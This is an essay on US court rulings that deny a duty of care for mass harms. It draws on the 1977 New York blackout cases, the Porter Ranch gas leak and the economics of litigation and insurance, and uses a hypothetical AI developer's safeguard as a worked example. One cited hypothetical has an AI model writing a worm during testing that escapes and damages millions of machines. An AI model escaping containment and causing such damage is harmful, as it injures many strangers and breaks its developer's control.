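# Denying a Duty of Care for Mass Harms: Efficient Rationing or Too Little Deterrence?

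## What it means to deny a duty of care because the harm is too widespread

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that lets people sue for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In the United States and other common-law countries, a claimant has to establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law gives damages for that kind of harm. Sometimes a judge adopts a no-duty rule, which says that the defendant owed no duty to a whole class of people. Their negligence claims then fail however careless the defendant was. One recurring reason for such a rule is that the harm is so widespread that recognising a duty would bring the courts too many claims or leave the defendant with too large a bill. Lawyers call this the floodgates argument.

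Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a digest of American case law on which judges often rely, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Geistfeld's *Social Value as a Policy-Based Limitation of the Ordinary Duty* examines the exception, under which a court may deny or limit the duty for "a particular class of cases" if it can state a principle or policy that warrants doing so. Judges make that decision, not juries. A jury decides whether a particular driver was going too fast, but a judge decides whether a party host owes a duty to the people a drunk guest runs over on the way home, and that ruling also governs claims by people who have not yet been hurt. Geistfeld reports that American judges made more of these rulings in the last decades of the twentieth century, as they came to share a wider worry about excessive liability.

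### The 1977 blackout and the man on the stairs

On the evening of 13 July 1977, lightning twice hit the transmission lines of Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), which supplies electricity to New York City and Westchester County. The regional power pool told Con Edison's system operator several times to shed load, meaning to drop some of the demand on the system, but there was evidence that he did not. At about 9:30 p.m. the whole system went down, and about three million customers lost power.

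Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued Con Edison for spoiled food and lost business in a case that illustrates the elements of negligence. Con Edison's rate schedule excused it from liability for interruptions due to ordinary negligence, so the chain had to prove gross negligence, a failure to exercise even slight care. The jury found gross negligence, found that it had caused the chain's loss, and set damages at $40,500. Gabrielli (1981), writing for a unanimous Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Con Edison*. The duty element was easily met because the chain was a Con Edison customer.

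Julius Strauss, 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day of the blackout, he went to the basement to fetch some and fell on the dark, defective stairs. He was also a Con Edison customer, but his contract covered only the electricity in his apartment. His landlord, Belle Realty, had a separate contract with Con Edison for the electricity on the stairs. The Court of Appeals had by then barred Con Edison from disputing its gross negligence again. In the intermediate appeal, *Strauss v Belle Realty Co*, a judge who favoured a duty wrote that the company could fairly easily have prevented the blackout.

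In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, Judge Kaye (1985), writing for five of the seven judges, nonetheless held that Con Edison owed Strauss no duty for his fall on the stairs. She based the decision on public policy, because the missing contract alone did not settle the question: New York courts had long let some people outside a contract sue over its careless performance. If a tenant could recover for a fall in the common areas, so could his guests, people making deliveries, customers of a darkened store and workers in an office building, and she thought it impossible to fix a "rational boundary" anywhere beyond the contract. The court had precedent for stopping there, having already rejected claims by the owner of a burned warehouse who blamed a water company for low pressure at the hydrants, and by factory workers who lost a day's pay when an explosion cut off the plant's electricity.

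The limit on Con Edison's duty is odd. The company would have owed Strauss a duty if he had fallen in his own kitchen, where he was a customer. Kaye left open whether the spouse of the person who pays the bill could recover for the same fall.

The effect of a no-duty rule is clearest in the cases that followed Strauss. Nicholas Longo fell down the stairs of his building on the night of the blackout, sued Con Edison and won a jury judgment of $78,138. In *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund* (1985), the New York Appellate Division overturned the judgment in two paragraphs because Strauss had decided the point. In a companion case, the New York Court of Appeals (1985) refused to make Con Edison contribute to the city's own potential liability, since that would have allowed the same claims indirectly. After the blackout of August 2003, Judge Soto (2005), in *Armstrong v City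 of New York, Inc*, dismissed a suit by New Jersey clammers who lost more than two weeks' work when sewage from the city's treatment plants closed the shellfish beds. They were remote victims, people with no contract or other dealings with the defendant, and their loss was pure economic loss, meaning that it did not result from injury to their own persons or property. Con Edison had filed evidence that it had not been careless in 2003, but the judge did not have to decide whether that was true.

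Two of the seven judges would have required Con Edison to prove that liability would be disastrous before they limited its duty. Judge Meyer, dissenting from Judge Kaye's majority opinion, accepted that judges should decide questions of duty and that some situations call for a limit. He objected that the majority had weighed the effect on the company but not on the injured, and had predicted disaster without evidence.

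### Three worries inside the floodgates argument

The most famous statement of the argument is half a century older. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., had a net worth of just over $1 million. The importer was insolvent, and one of its employees had entered more than $700,000 of fictitious sales in the ledger. The accountants supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, relied on a copy, lost its money and won a jury verdict of $187,576. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) agreed that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but held that the accountants owed the lender only a duty to avoid fraud. Otherwise, he wrote, one overlooked forgery might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate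 time to an indeterminate class".

Judges in later cases have drawn on that sentence as if it described a single danger. The floodgates label covers at least three separate worries, and a case can raise one without the others.

One worry is that there will be too many claims for the courts. Judges, juries and lawyers would cost money even if every claim were small and the defendant were rich. In a 2001 ruling that Soto quotes, the Court of Appeals described its Strauss decision as a way to avoid "the suits of millions of electricity consumers".

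A different worry is that the total will be too large for the defendant. The number of claimants hardly matters here, since a single very large loss can also ruin a company. Corwin and Miles (1978), in *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, a study for the US Department of Energy, put the cost of the blackout above $350 million and called that a lower bound. Looting and arson made up almost half of it, and much of the rest fell on Con Edison, government and other public services, so the figure does not measure what the injured could have claimed. Con Edison argued in another case that it faced more than $200 million in blackout claims, according to Quimbee's *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York*. The majority did not investigate whether a sum like that would have crushed the company.

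Another concern is the lack of a principled stopping point, meaning that a court that lets one claimant in has no good reason to keep the next one out. *Ultramares* is an almost pure example. It had one claimant and a sum that a jury had already fixed, but Cardozo was worried about everyone else who might have read the balance sheet. Conversely, liability can be enormous and still be determinate. In the Supreme Court of Canada's 2017 *Livent* ruling against the auditor Deloitte, according to a note by the law firm Siskinds, the majority took the view that a single company's claim for a determinate value does not raise indeterminate liability at all.

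The distinction matters because the worries call for different solutions. A court swamped with similar claims might hear them together, a legislature might cap a ruinous total, and where a boundary is missing, someone needs to draw one, even if it is slightly arbitrary. A no-duty rule addresses all three worries at once, which is much of its appeal, but it also lets a judge invoke all three without saying which of them justifies the result. Kaye refers to controllable limits, crushing exposure and the impossibility of a rational boundary, but doesn't quantify any of them.

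### How economists judge a liability rule

Scholars of law and economics have a test that does require numbers, at least in principle. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, traces it to a 1970 book by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi: the law should minimise the sum of what accidents cost and what it costs to avoid them, and the expense of running the legal system counts as well. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the first two parts as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, h is the harm if an accident happens, and p(x) is the probability of the accident, which falls as x rises. Expected litigation costs come on top. The damages themselves do not enter this sum, because a payment from injurer to victim only moves the loss from one to the other. They matter through what the prospect of paying them leads people to do. (Calabresi also counted the benefit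 of spreading a loss over many people, which gives compensation some value of its own.)

Not everyone accepts this test. Coleman came to think that the emphasis on costs had done tort theory more harm than good, since one could just as well say that tort law is about wrongs or violated rights. The legal philosophers John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, whose view Geistfeld discusses, hold that social costs cannot cancel a wrongly injured person's claim to redress. On that view, a floodgates ruling is suspect from the start. But New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, a 2001 suit against gun makers, that any extension of duty must reflect how far its social benefits outweigh its costs. If judges refuse a duty on those grounds, it is fair to check whether they weighed the costs and benefits correctly.

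The same kind of comparison can define carelessness. In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Under his test, an owner who leaves out adequate precautions is negligent if their burden B is less than the probability P that the barge will break away multiplied by the gravity L of the resulting injury, or B < PL. The court applied this test and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

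Taken literally, PL is the whole expected loss, so it is the right figure to compare with a precaution's cost only if the precaution removes the risk altogether, which few do. In Shavell's more useful version, a precaution that costs x and lowers the probability of a harm of size h from p to p′ is worth taking if x < (p − p′)h. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, likewise argue that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern theorists use under his name.

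An actor's care level is how much it spends on precaution while carrying on an activity, and its activity level is how much of the activity it carries on. For a driver, speed is a matter of care and miles driven are a matter of activity, and negligence law mostly regulates speed. Shavell shows that actors engage in too much of the activity under negligence, even when they take reasonable care. Let x* be the level of care that minimises x + p(x)h. Each round of the activity then costs x* in care and leaves an expected harm of p(x*)h. Under strict liability, where the defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care, an actor bears both amounts and stops when the gain from one more round no longer covers them. Under negligence, an actor who takes care x* owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it carries on until the gain from one more round falls to x*.

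### The safeguard example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a mass harm of $20 billion. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%, reducing expected harm from $100 million a year to $40 million. The safeguard would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year, $30 million more than it costs, so a developer that went without it would fail the Hand test.

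Suppose also that the developer could pay $20 billion if it had to, which is a large assumption, and that there are no litigation costs. Under negligence, the developer would face expected damages of $100 million a year without the safeguard. Buying it costs $30 million and ends the liability, so the developer buys it. The victims bear the remaining $40 million a year of expected harm, which therefore doesn't affect the developer's decision about how much AI to develop. Under strict liability, the developer would also buy the safeguard, but it would bear that $40 million itself. Under a no-duty rule, it owes nothing either way, so spending the $30 million would not reduce the damages it pays.

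American law probably starts from a duty of care here. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that the general duty of reasonable care already applies to frontier AI developers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages property on millions of machines. Nearly all the machines' owners might be strangers to the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because the liability would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". If a judge did that for a harm like the worm, would the savings in legal costs, ruined firms and lost useful activity outweigh the loss of precautions that developers no longer had reason to take?

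## The argument from the cost of handling claims

A lawsuit takes up the time of lawyers, witnesses and a judge, and the person who files it pays for only part of that. In *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, Shavell (1981) compared a person's reasons for suing with the costs and benefits to society. Someone deciding whether to sue weighs their own legal bill against what they expect to win. They have no reason to count the defendant's bill or the court's, which by itself would lead people to sue too often. They also have no reason to count the main social benefit of lawsuits, which is that the fear of being sued makes potential injurers more careful, and leaving this out may lead people to sue too seldom.

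Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives an example of each, both under strict liability. In the first, an accident has a 10% chance of happening and costs the victim $10,000, and the injurer can't change those odds. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000. Every victim sues, so society spends an expected $500 on legal costs and prevents no accidents. In the second, the legal costs are the same but the loss is only $1,000, and the injurer could cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 1% by spending $10. No victim would spend $3,000 to win $1,000, so the injurer has no reason to spend the $10, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, the expected total cost would be $10 plus 1% of $6,000 (the loss and both legal bills), or $70. Lawsuits that cost five times the amount at stake can therefore still be worthwhile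 if the threat of them prevents enough accidents.

Let q be the probability of a harm h when nobody sues, q′ the lower probability when people do, x the cost of the precaution that the threat of suit brings about, and c the legal costs of both sides and the state. Suits are socially worthwhile if q′c < (q − q′)h − x, that is, if the expected legal costs are less than the net gain from prevention. But a victim has reason to sue whenever their own share of c is less than h, and the two conditions need not agree.

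This is the strongest argument for the rationing defence. Claimants will keep suing where the condition fails because it pays them to, but a judge can stop the whole class of claims by denying a duty. Denying a duty is also cheap. Nockleby (2020), a critic of such rulings, points out in *When Losses Are Too Big* that a judge who finds no duty can dismiss the case on the complaint alone, before the parties exchange evidence. Arguing about carelessness or causation would mean spending much of the money the rule is supposed to save.

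The cost argument may be weaker under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell notes that in a perfectly working negligence system, nobody sues a careful defendant, because they would lose. The threat of suit is enough to make defendants take care, so there are no legal costs to ration. In practice, courts make mistakes and claimants sue careful defendants, so Shavell thinks there may still be too many suits under negligence, but probably fewer than under strict liability.

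### What mass litigation has cost

The best-known measurements come from asbestos litigation. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* counts about 730,000 people in the United States who filed claims from the early 1970s to the end of 2002, at a cost to businesses and insurers of more than $70 billion. About 42 cents of each dollar reached the claimants. Defence costs took 31 cents, and the claimants' lawyers and related costs took the other 27, so delivering a dollar to claimants took about $1.38 in expenses. RAND had put the claimants' share at 37 cents in 1983, according to EHS Today, so it rose by only about 5 cents in two decades. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, estimates that the liability system as a whole also spends more than a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

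Those figures show that litigation is expensive, but whether it is wasteful also depends on how much harm it prevents, and the evidence on that is thin. Shavell suspects that it prevents little in two of the largest areas of American litigation, car accidents and product liability, because drivers already have good reasons not to crash and manufacturers who injure their customers tend to lose them. If he is right, these incentives account for most of the care they take, and liability adds a large legal bill.

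I find this plausible for toasters, but it doesn't apply well to remote victims, because a firm can't lose the business of people who were never its customers. Unless regulators step in or the firm's customers care what happens to strangers, liability may provide most of the firm's incentive to take care, and no-duty rules usually exclude remote victims.

### Losses that are someone else's gain

The second part of the rationing defence concerns what the lawsuits are about. In August 1917 the steamship *Bjornefjord* was in dock for a new propeller. A dry dock worker carelessly dropped the propeller, and making another took two weeks (Quimbee). The charterers, who had hired the ship from her owners, sued for the loss of her use during that time and won in both lower courts. Holmes (1927) reversed for the US Supreme Court in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, holding that the dry dock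 had damaged the owners' property and that the charterers' contract with the owners did not give them a claim of their own. The case became the leading American authority for denying recovery for pure economic loss.

In 1982 the legal scholar William Bishop offered an economic reason for the rule. *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort* (Gómez and Ruiz, 2002) describes it as the most influential reason among economists. Suppose a careless builder blocks the road to a shop. The shop loses a week's sales, and its customers buy the same goods from a competitor. The owner's loss is real, but the competitor gains about as much, so society is no poorer apart from the cost of repairing the road. If the builder had to compensate the first shop in full and could not collect from the competitor, he would pay more than the harm he caused society. He would then spend too much on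 precaution or build too little.

The argument is good but limited. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005), in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, accept its premise and conclude that the law should compensate economic loss only to the extent that it is a loss to society. The dispute is about how often economic loss is also a social loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer (2007), in *The core of pure economic loss*, argue that it is in most cases, because the blocked shop, its staff and its stock sit idle for a week, and because the competitor could only serve the extra customers by having spare capacity, which costs money to keep. They regard spare capacity as a form of precaution, since it reduces the harm when a road closes.

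*Robins* fits Bishop's argument poorly, since the *Bjornefjord* was out of use for two weeks and nobody else was sailing her. Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop qualified his arguments so heavily that his main points could be hard to make out. Rizzo's own explanation, as Gómez and Ruiz summarise it, fits the case better. If only the party with the physical damage can sue, everyone else has a reason to arrange compensation in their contracts with that party, and one lawsuit replaces several. A charterer can negotiate with a shipowner over who bears the cost of delays. But many victims have no such contract. A restaurant that loses business when a bridge closes has probably never dealt with the bridge's owner, and it can't ask its diners to sign contracts either.

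The rule also separates transfers from real losses poorly. If a careless neighbour burns down a shop, the owner can usually recover lost profits as well as the building, although competitors gain as many customers as they would from a blocked road. Gómez and Ruiz add that if courts applied the transfer argument consistently, even workers with broken legs probably couldn't recover lost wages. In *The Failure of Universal Theories of Tort Law*, Goudkamp and Murphy tested the judge and scholar Richard Posner's economic theory against several areas of law in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the duty rules for pure economic loss. They concluded that it did not fit. So the transfer argument may justify some of the results, but courts don't seem to be applying it.

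### The gas leak and the five-mile line

Courts mostly talk about where liability should stop. In October 2015 a well at Southern California Gas Company's underground storage site near Los Angeles began to leak, and the company took four months to control it. About 15,000 people moved out of the neighbourhood of Porter Ranch, and the businesses that depended on them lost much of their trade. A taekwondo school, a day care and a restaurant were among those that sued on behalf of every business within five miles. None of the named businesses claimed injury or property damage. The trial judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that companies that don't face the full cost of accidents will spend too little on avoiding them.

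Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the gas company owed local businesses no duty to guard against purely economic losses. He could see no reason to pay a business 4.9 miles from the leak but not one 5.1 miles away, a supplier ten miles away that depended on orders from Porter Ranch, or the employees of all these businesses. The losses also had no obvious end date, because the businesses said that trade would never fully recover while the site stayed open. He conceded that his own rule was arbitrary too, and called it only the "least-worst rule" available. A footnote leaves open whether the same problems arise in cyberspace.

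Courts in Illinois, Iowa, Massachusetts, New York and West Virginia had already reached similar results after floods, bridge accidents and a collapsed office tower. Cuéllar found one clear exception, a 1985 New Jersey decision that let an airline sue over a railway fire that shut its terminal for twelve hours. He quotes the legal scholar Robert Rabin, who also saw that decision as isolated.

Rabin is also the leading proponent of a pragmatic explanation for this near-unanimity. A crash in a tunnel physically injures a few people and delays thousands, and each delay causes further losses to employers, customers and suppliers. Judges use physical harm as a boundary because it is naturally limited and financial harm isn't. This seems right to me as a description of what judges worry about, but it justifies less than it appears to. Gómez and Ruiz object that accidents with vast numbers of financial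 victims are rare, that courts now handle mass claims routinely, and that many pure economic loss cases have a single claimant. *Robins*, for example, concerned two weeks' lost use of one ship under one charter. Gómez and Ruiz still accept that litigation costs belong in the analysis.

Nockleby, who had helped organise a brief on the businesses' side, thinks the court could have limited recovery to the roughly four hundred businesses inside the evacuation zone, for the period of the evacuation. He cites an Australian case in which an insecticide contaminated cattle. The court allowed claims by farmers, feedlots and meat buyers who had handled the affected animals or their meat, but refused claims by transporters of cotton waste. California itself limits claims for the shock of seeing someone hurt to close relatives who were at the scene. Cuéllar relies on the precedent for this limit to show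 that hard rules work better than case-by-case judgment, which it does, but it also shows that a hard rule can allow some claims.

Cuéllar's better reply is that a duty meant to encourage care could discourage evacuations. A company that owes money to every business in an evacuation zone will want the zone to be small, and officials often depend on the company for information about the danger. This is a serious objection to Nockleby's boundary, but a less serious one to a boundary the company can't influence, such as a share of income. California's legislature chose something like that for oil spills, where people who earn at least 25% of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover lost profits without proving fault.

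The ruling also left a good deal of liability in place. The company still owed a duty to avoid bodily injury and property damage, and it told the court that about 50,000 people were suing for property damage in other cases. It had also spent about $450 million on remedial measures. A company in that position still has reasons to inspect its wells. The New York ruling against Julius Strauss went further, since he was suing over bodily injuries. The transfer argument doesn't support that decision, because his injuries produced no corresponding gain for anyone else.

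### Victims' own insurance

The third part of the defence is that victims can insure themselves more cheaply than injurers can insure against liability to them. In *Testbank*, a 1985 federal appeals case that Cuéllar discusses, two ships collided near the mouth of the Mississippi and spilled about 12 tons of a toxic chemical, which stopped fishing across four hundred square miles. The court refused to compensate the tackle shops, seafood restaurants and boat rental firms. It reasoned that a tackle shop knows roughly what it earns in a month, so an insurer can price a policy for it, while a shipowner doesn't know how many tackle shops there are or what they earn. Insurance also saves administrative costs, because a shop that claims on its own policy has to show that it lost money but doesn't have to prove that a stranger was careless.

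The argument is weakest in assuming that victims have such policies. Cuéllar admits that many of the business interruption policies on sale might not cover losses like those in Porter Ranch. He suggests that insurers may see an opportunity now that businesses know they can't sue. He may be right, but this is a guess about a future market, and new policies would come too late for the taekwondo school. The argument is stronger for physical injuries, since medical, life and disability insurance are common, and Shavell accepts that they reduce the need for liability as a means of compensation.

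Liability is also meant to deter, though, and if the victim's insurer pays and the injurer pays nothing, liability gives the injurer no reason to take care. Some legal systems preserve both compensation and deterrence. In Germany, Gómez and Ruiz report, an employer goes on paying an injured worker's wages for a time and can then recover the money from the person who caused the injury. The worker gets paid quickly, and the claim passes to a party better placed to pursue it. An insurer that has paid many victims could likewise pursue their claims together. But this works only if the injurer owed the victim a duty, because otherwise the victim has no claim for the employer or insurer to take over.

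### The safeguard example with handling costs

When we assumed litigation was free, the safeguard prevented $60 million of expected harm a year for $30 million. Even with the safeguard, there is a 0.2% chance each year of the $20 billion harm. Suppose now that every victim would then bring a separate claim. The table shows that whether the duty is worth enforcing depends on how the harm is spread among victims. The second and fourth rows double the number of victims, and therefore the total harm, but the safeguard still costs $30 million.

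| People harmed | Loss each | Handling cost per claim | Yearly gain from the safeguard | Expected yearly handling cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $30 million | $12 million | +$18 million |
| 400,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $90 million | $24 million | +$66 million |
| 100 million | $200 | $300 | $30 million | $60 million | −$30 million |
| 200 million | $200 | $300 | $90 million | $120 million | −$30 million |

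With $100,000 losses, the duty is worth having, and doubling the disaster makes it more so. With $200 losses, it isn't worth enforcing claim by claim. The victims might well sue anyway: if they bear about half of the legal costs, as Shavell's figures suggest, each would spend $150 to win $200. So the handling-cost argument depends on the loss per claimant, relative to what a claim costs to process. The total harm, which is what tends to alarm judges, does not strengthen it. (A class action or a compensation fund could bring the $300 down, which would change the answer for small losses.)

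The assumed handling cost of $30,000 a claim may be too low. In the first row, the duty breaks even at $75,000 a claim. RAND's asbestos totals imply very roughly $56,000 of handling per claimant, which would put the yearly cost at about $22 million, still below the $30 million gain. But asbestos claimants received only about $40,000 each on average, and people spend more on lawyers when more is at stake. If handling cost $1.38 for every dollar of a $100,000 loss, the yearly cost would be about $55 million and the duty would fail the test. So I don't think one can dismiss the cost argument when losses are moderately serious, at least if litigation is as expensive as it was for asbestos.

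However, these sums assume that every victim sues even if the developer bought the safeguard, and under negligence those claims should fail. If half the victims did not sue for that reason, the $55 million would fall to about $28 million. The margin is also much wider for the worst injuries. If the same $20 billion consisted of 2,000 deaths, counted at $10 million each, handling would have to cost more than $7.5 million per death to outweigh the gain from the safeguard.

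## The argument from ruinous and uninsurable liability

The handling-cost argument depends on how much each claimant lost, but defenders of no-duty rules have another that depends on the total. A firm that deals with millions of people can injure a large share of them with a single error. The damages may then exceed the firm's equity (its assets minus its debts). Insurance might not help, because insurers struggle to spread losses that strike everyone at once, or to price coverage for an unknown number of claimants. So the firm fails after the accident, withdraws before one happens, or raises its prices so far that many customers give up the service. If the service was worth more than the harm it risked, the public ends up worse off than if the courts had rejected the victims' claims.

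This fear of crushing liability has respectable legal support. Judge Meyer, dissenting from Kaye's opinion in the Strauss case, quoted a standard treatise in which William Prosser and Page Keeton observed that courts tend to put losses on utilities, manufacturers and car owners, who can pass them on through rates, prices and insurance. Prosser and Keeton made an exception for liability to an unlimited number of unknown people that is "incapable of being estimated or insured against in advance".

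### Why one large loss costs more to insure than many small ones

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and each has a 0.2% chance of burning down in a given year. The insurer expects 200 fires and $40 million in claims. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is about 14 fires, or $2.8 million, so a reserve of $12 million on top of the premiums would be enough in nearly every year.

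The developer in the safeguard example also has an expected loss of $40 million a year once it has bought the safeguard, but here that means a 0.2% chance of losing $20 billion. The victims' losses are correlated, meaning they all happen together or not at all. An insurer would pay nothing in almost every year and 500 times the average in the bad year. It can't save up for that out of premiums, so it needs $20 billion of capital from the first day. Its investors can keep the money in government bonds, but they will want a higher return than bonds pay because they might lose it all. If the extra return, plus taxes and management costs, comes to 5% of the capital a year, an insurer with no other business has to charge $40 million a year for expected claims and $1 billion for capital.

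Most insurers have other business. A reinsurer, which sells insurance to insurers, might cover twenty independent risks with the same odds and size, such as an earthquake in one country and a hurricane in another. Two of them would strike in the same year only about once in 1,350 years, so $20 billion of capital could back all twenty.

Insurers also divide large risks into layers, with each covering one slice of the loss, such as the part between $5 billion and $5.5 billion. Forty companies could each take a $500 million slice. Suppose each already holds capital against unrelated risks and needs to add only capital equal to a tenth of its slice. The table compares these arrangements with a policy limit, a cap on what the insurer will pay.

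| Arrangement | Capital for this risk | Expected claims per year | Yearly cost of capital | Yearly price | Loss left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer with no other business | $20 billion | $40 million | $1 billion | $1.04 billion | None |
| Forty diversified insurers, in layers | $2 billion | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million | None |
| Reinsurer with twenty independent risks | $1 billion | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million | None |
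| One insurer with no other business, $1 billion limit | $1 billion | $2 million | $50 million | $52 million | $19 billion |

A firm that made $500 million a year before insurance couldn't pay the first price but could pay any of the others. Correlation between losses within one disaster therefore matters much less if insurers can combine that disaster's risk with unrelated risks. That requires such risks to exist and enough insurers to want a share, which is far from clear for AI developers whose models might have the same flaw. Capacity can also disappear, since American insurers sharply cut liability cover in the mid-1980s.

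Coverage up to the policy limit is cheap mainly because the limit leaves out most of the loss. But the limit does deal with the problem of an open-ended class of claimants, at least for the insurer. An insurer that will pay at most $1 billion has to estimate the chance of a disaster at least that large. It doesn't need to know who will sue or how many people will.

Another option is to collect the money after the accident. Under the American scheme for nuclear accidents, reactor owners owe a second layer of payments only if the first layer of insurance runs out. Con Edison's *Projection of Ability to Pay $20,000,000 Retrospective Premium Adjustment* (1982) showed the nuclear regulator that the company had the cash to pay its share. This approach avoids keeping the money with an insurer for decades, but someone has to check that the owners will be able to pay.

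A negligence rule, under which a careful developer should owe nothing, helps less than one might expect. No large organisation can guarantee that its employees will never be careless, and courts make mistakes. If courts held the developer liable after a quarter of disasters, expected claims would fall from $40 million to $10 million a year. But the insurer with no other business would still need $20 billion of capital and would still charge about $1 billion, because that price depends almost entirely on the size of the possible loss rather than its likelihood.

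A no-duty rule spares the developer the premium, but the losses are just as correlated. If 200,000 people each lose $100,000 on the same day, their own insurers face the same $20 billion. Those insurers may absorb it more easily, because there are many of them and they cover many other kinds of risk. Victims without insurance have nothing set aside. The argument therefore supports a no-duty rule only if the victims' side can carry the risk more cheaply than the defendant's, which isn't obvious when the defendant is a large company and the victims are tenants.

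### Was Con Edison facing ruin?

Meyer pointed out that the precedents Kaye cited gave no way to tell when liability is crushing. They also concerned accounting, medicine and parking, where he thought a business might struggle to absorb a large loss or pass it on. Con Edison, by contrast, could apply to the state's Public Service Commission for higher rates, a lower return for its shareholders, or both.

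The company's accounts roughly indicate what it could have paid. Corwin and Miles put its 1977 revenue at slightly over $3 billion, and Con Edison later reported a profit of $323.6 million for that year. A plausible return on equity for a regulated utility is 10% to 13%, which would put Con Edison's equity at about $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion. The table compares four measures of the blackout with those figures.

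| Measure | Amount | Share of 1977 revenue | Share of 1977 profit | Share of estimated equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits pending by 1978, without class actions | $19.9 million | 0.7% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Con Edison's own figure for total claims | Over $200 million | 7% | 62% | 6–8% |
| Lower bound for the blackout's total cost | $350 million | 12% | 108% | 11–14% |
| Largest class action | $10 billion | 330% | 31 years' profit | 3–4 times |

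The Manhattan borough president's $10 billion suit, which makes up almost all of the money demanded from Con Edison in court, would have been crushing if it had succeeded in full. By contrast, 78 of the other suits were in the small claims court, for a combined $26,300. Corwin and Miles saw no connection between the sums in the lawsuits and the losses they could trace. More people could still have sued after 1978. According to *Con Ed tells how it happened*, the company had received over 4,000 claims soon after the blackout and did not expect to honour them.

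The $350 million figure is too high in some respects and too low in others. It includes $65 million that Con Edison planned to spend on new equipment, which no victim could have claimed. It also includes $155.4 million of damage to small businesses from looting and arson. According to LexPlug's *Lilpan Food Corp. v. Consolidated Edison Co*, a New York trial court held in 1985 that Con Edison owed no duty to a South Bronx supermarket for its looting losses, even though the supermarket was a customer. Relying heavily on that decision here would be circular, because it is another no-duty ruling. But courts have often hesitated to make a careless company pay for other people's crimes, so Con Edison was never likely to have to pay for most of the looting.

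A second government study, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cost of an Urban Blackout* (1978), estimated the losses at about $310 million, of which 39% was riot damage. Another $73.5 million was a rough estimate of business lost in the rest of the country, a pure economic loss for which courts usually refuse claims. The study also estimated that New York businesses recovered 91% of their lost output within days, since people who couldn't buy a suit, for example, on the day of the blackout bought one later.

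However, Corwin and Miles left out individuals' losses, including injuries of the kind at issue in Strauss. They counted 204 injured civilians, 436 injured police officers and 80 injured firefighters, but did not estimate what the injuries cost. If each of those civilians had a claim as large as Nicholas Longo's judgment of $78,138, the total would have been about $16 million. The count probably missed many people who fell on dark stairs at home. With ten times as many claims, the total would have been about $160 million, or half of the company's profit for one year. This is a crude estimate, and a few very severe injuries could raise it, but it would have to be far too low for the true total to reach the company's equity.

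Even that overstates how much liability depended on the ruling, since Con Edison's customers could sue it for gross negligence either way. The court needed to know how much the claims of injured non-customers would add to the company's liability.

Insurance might also have been feasible. Suppose an insurer with no other business held $350 million in capital at an extra cost of 5% a year, or $17.5 million. New York had citywide blackouts in 1965 and 1977, so suppose also that one happens every twelve years and costs the full $350 million. Expected claims would add $29 million a year, for a premium of about $47 million, or 1.6% of Con Edison's revenue. An insurer would have had good reason to doubt that estimate, because looting and arson were negligible in 1965 but the city had 1,037 fires in 1977. Still, the premium could have been several times higher without threatening the supply of electricity.

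Kaye's best answer is that she was making a rule for future blackouts as well as the one in 1977. A week without power in January could kill far more people than a day without it in July, and claims for ten times the study's lower bound would have exceeded the company's estimated equity. Crushing liability therefore remains possible, but the facts of 1977 make it hard to defend her view that the danger was too obvious to need evidence.

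### Passing the loss on to customers

Meyer's point about rates is arithmetically sound. Con Edison had 2.7 million customers in 1977, so recovering $350 million from them would have cost an average of $130 each, or $13 a year over ten years before interest. Businesses would have paid much more than the average and households less.

But the company could not count on doing this. Electricity Forum's *Con Edison Customers to Receive Small Rebate* describes a later dispute over shutdowns at Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant the company had owned. State officials fought for three years to stop it from charging customers for the shutdowns. The company agreed in a proposed settlement to refund nearly $45.5 million and forgo $89.5 million in rate increases. A regulator might well likewise have made shareholders bear damages for gross negligence.

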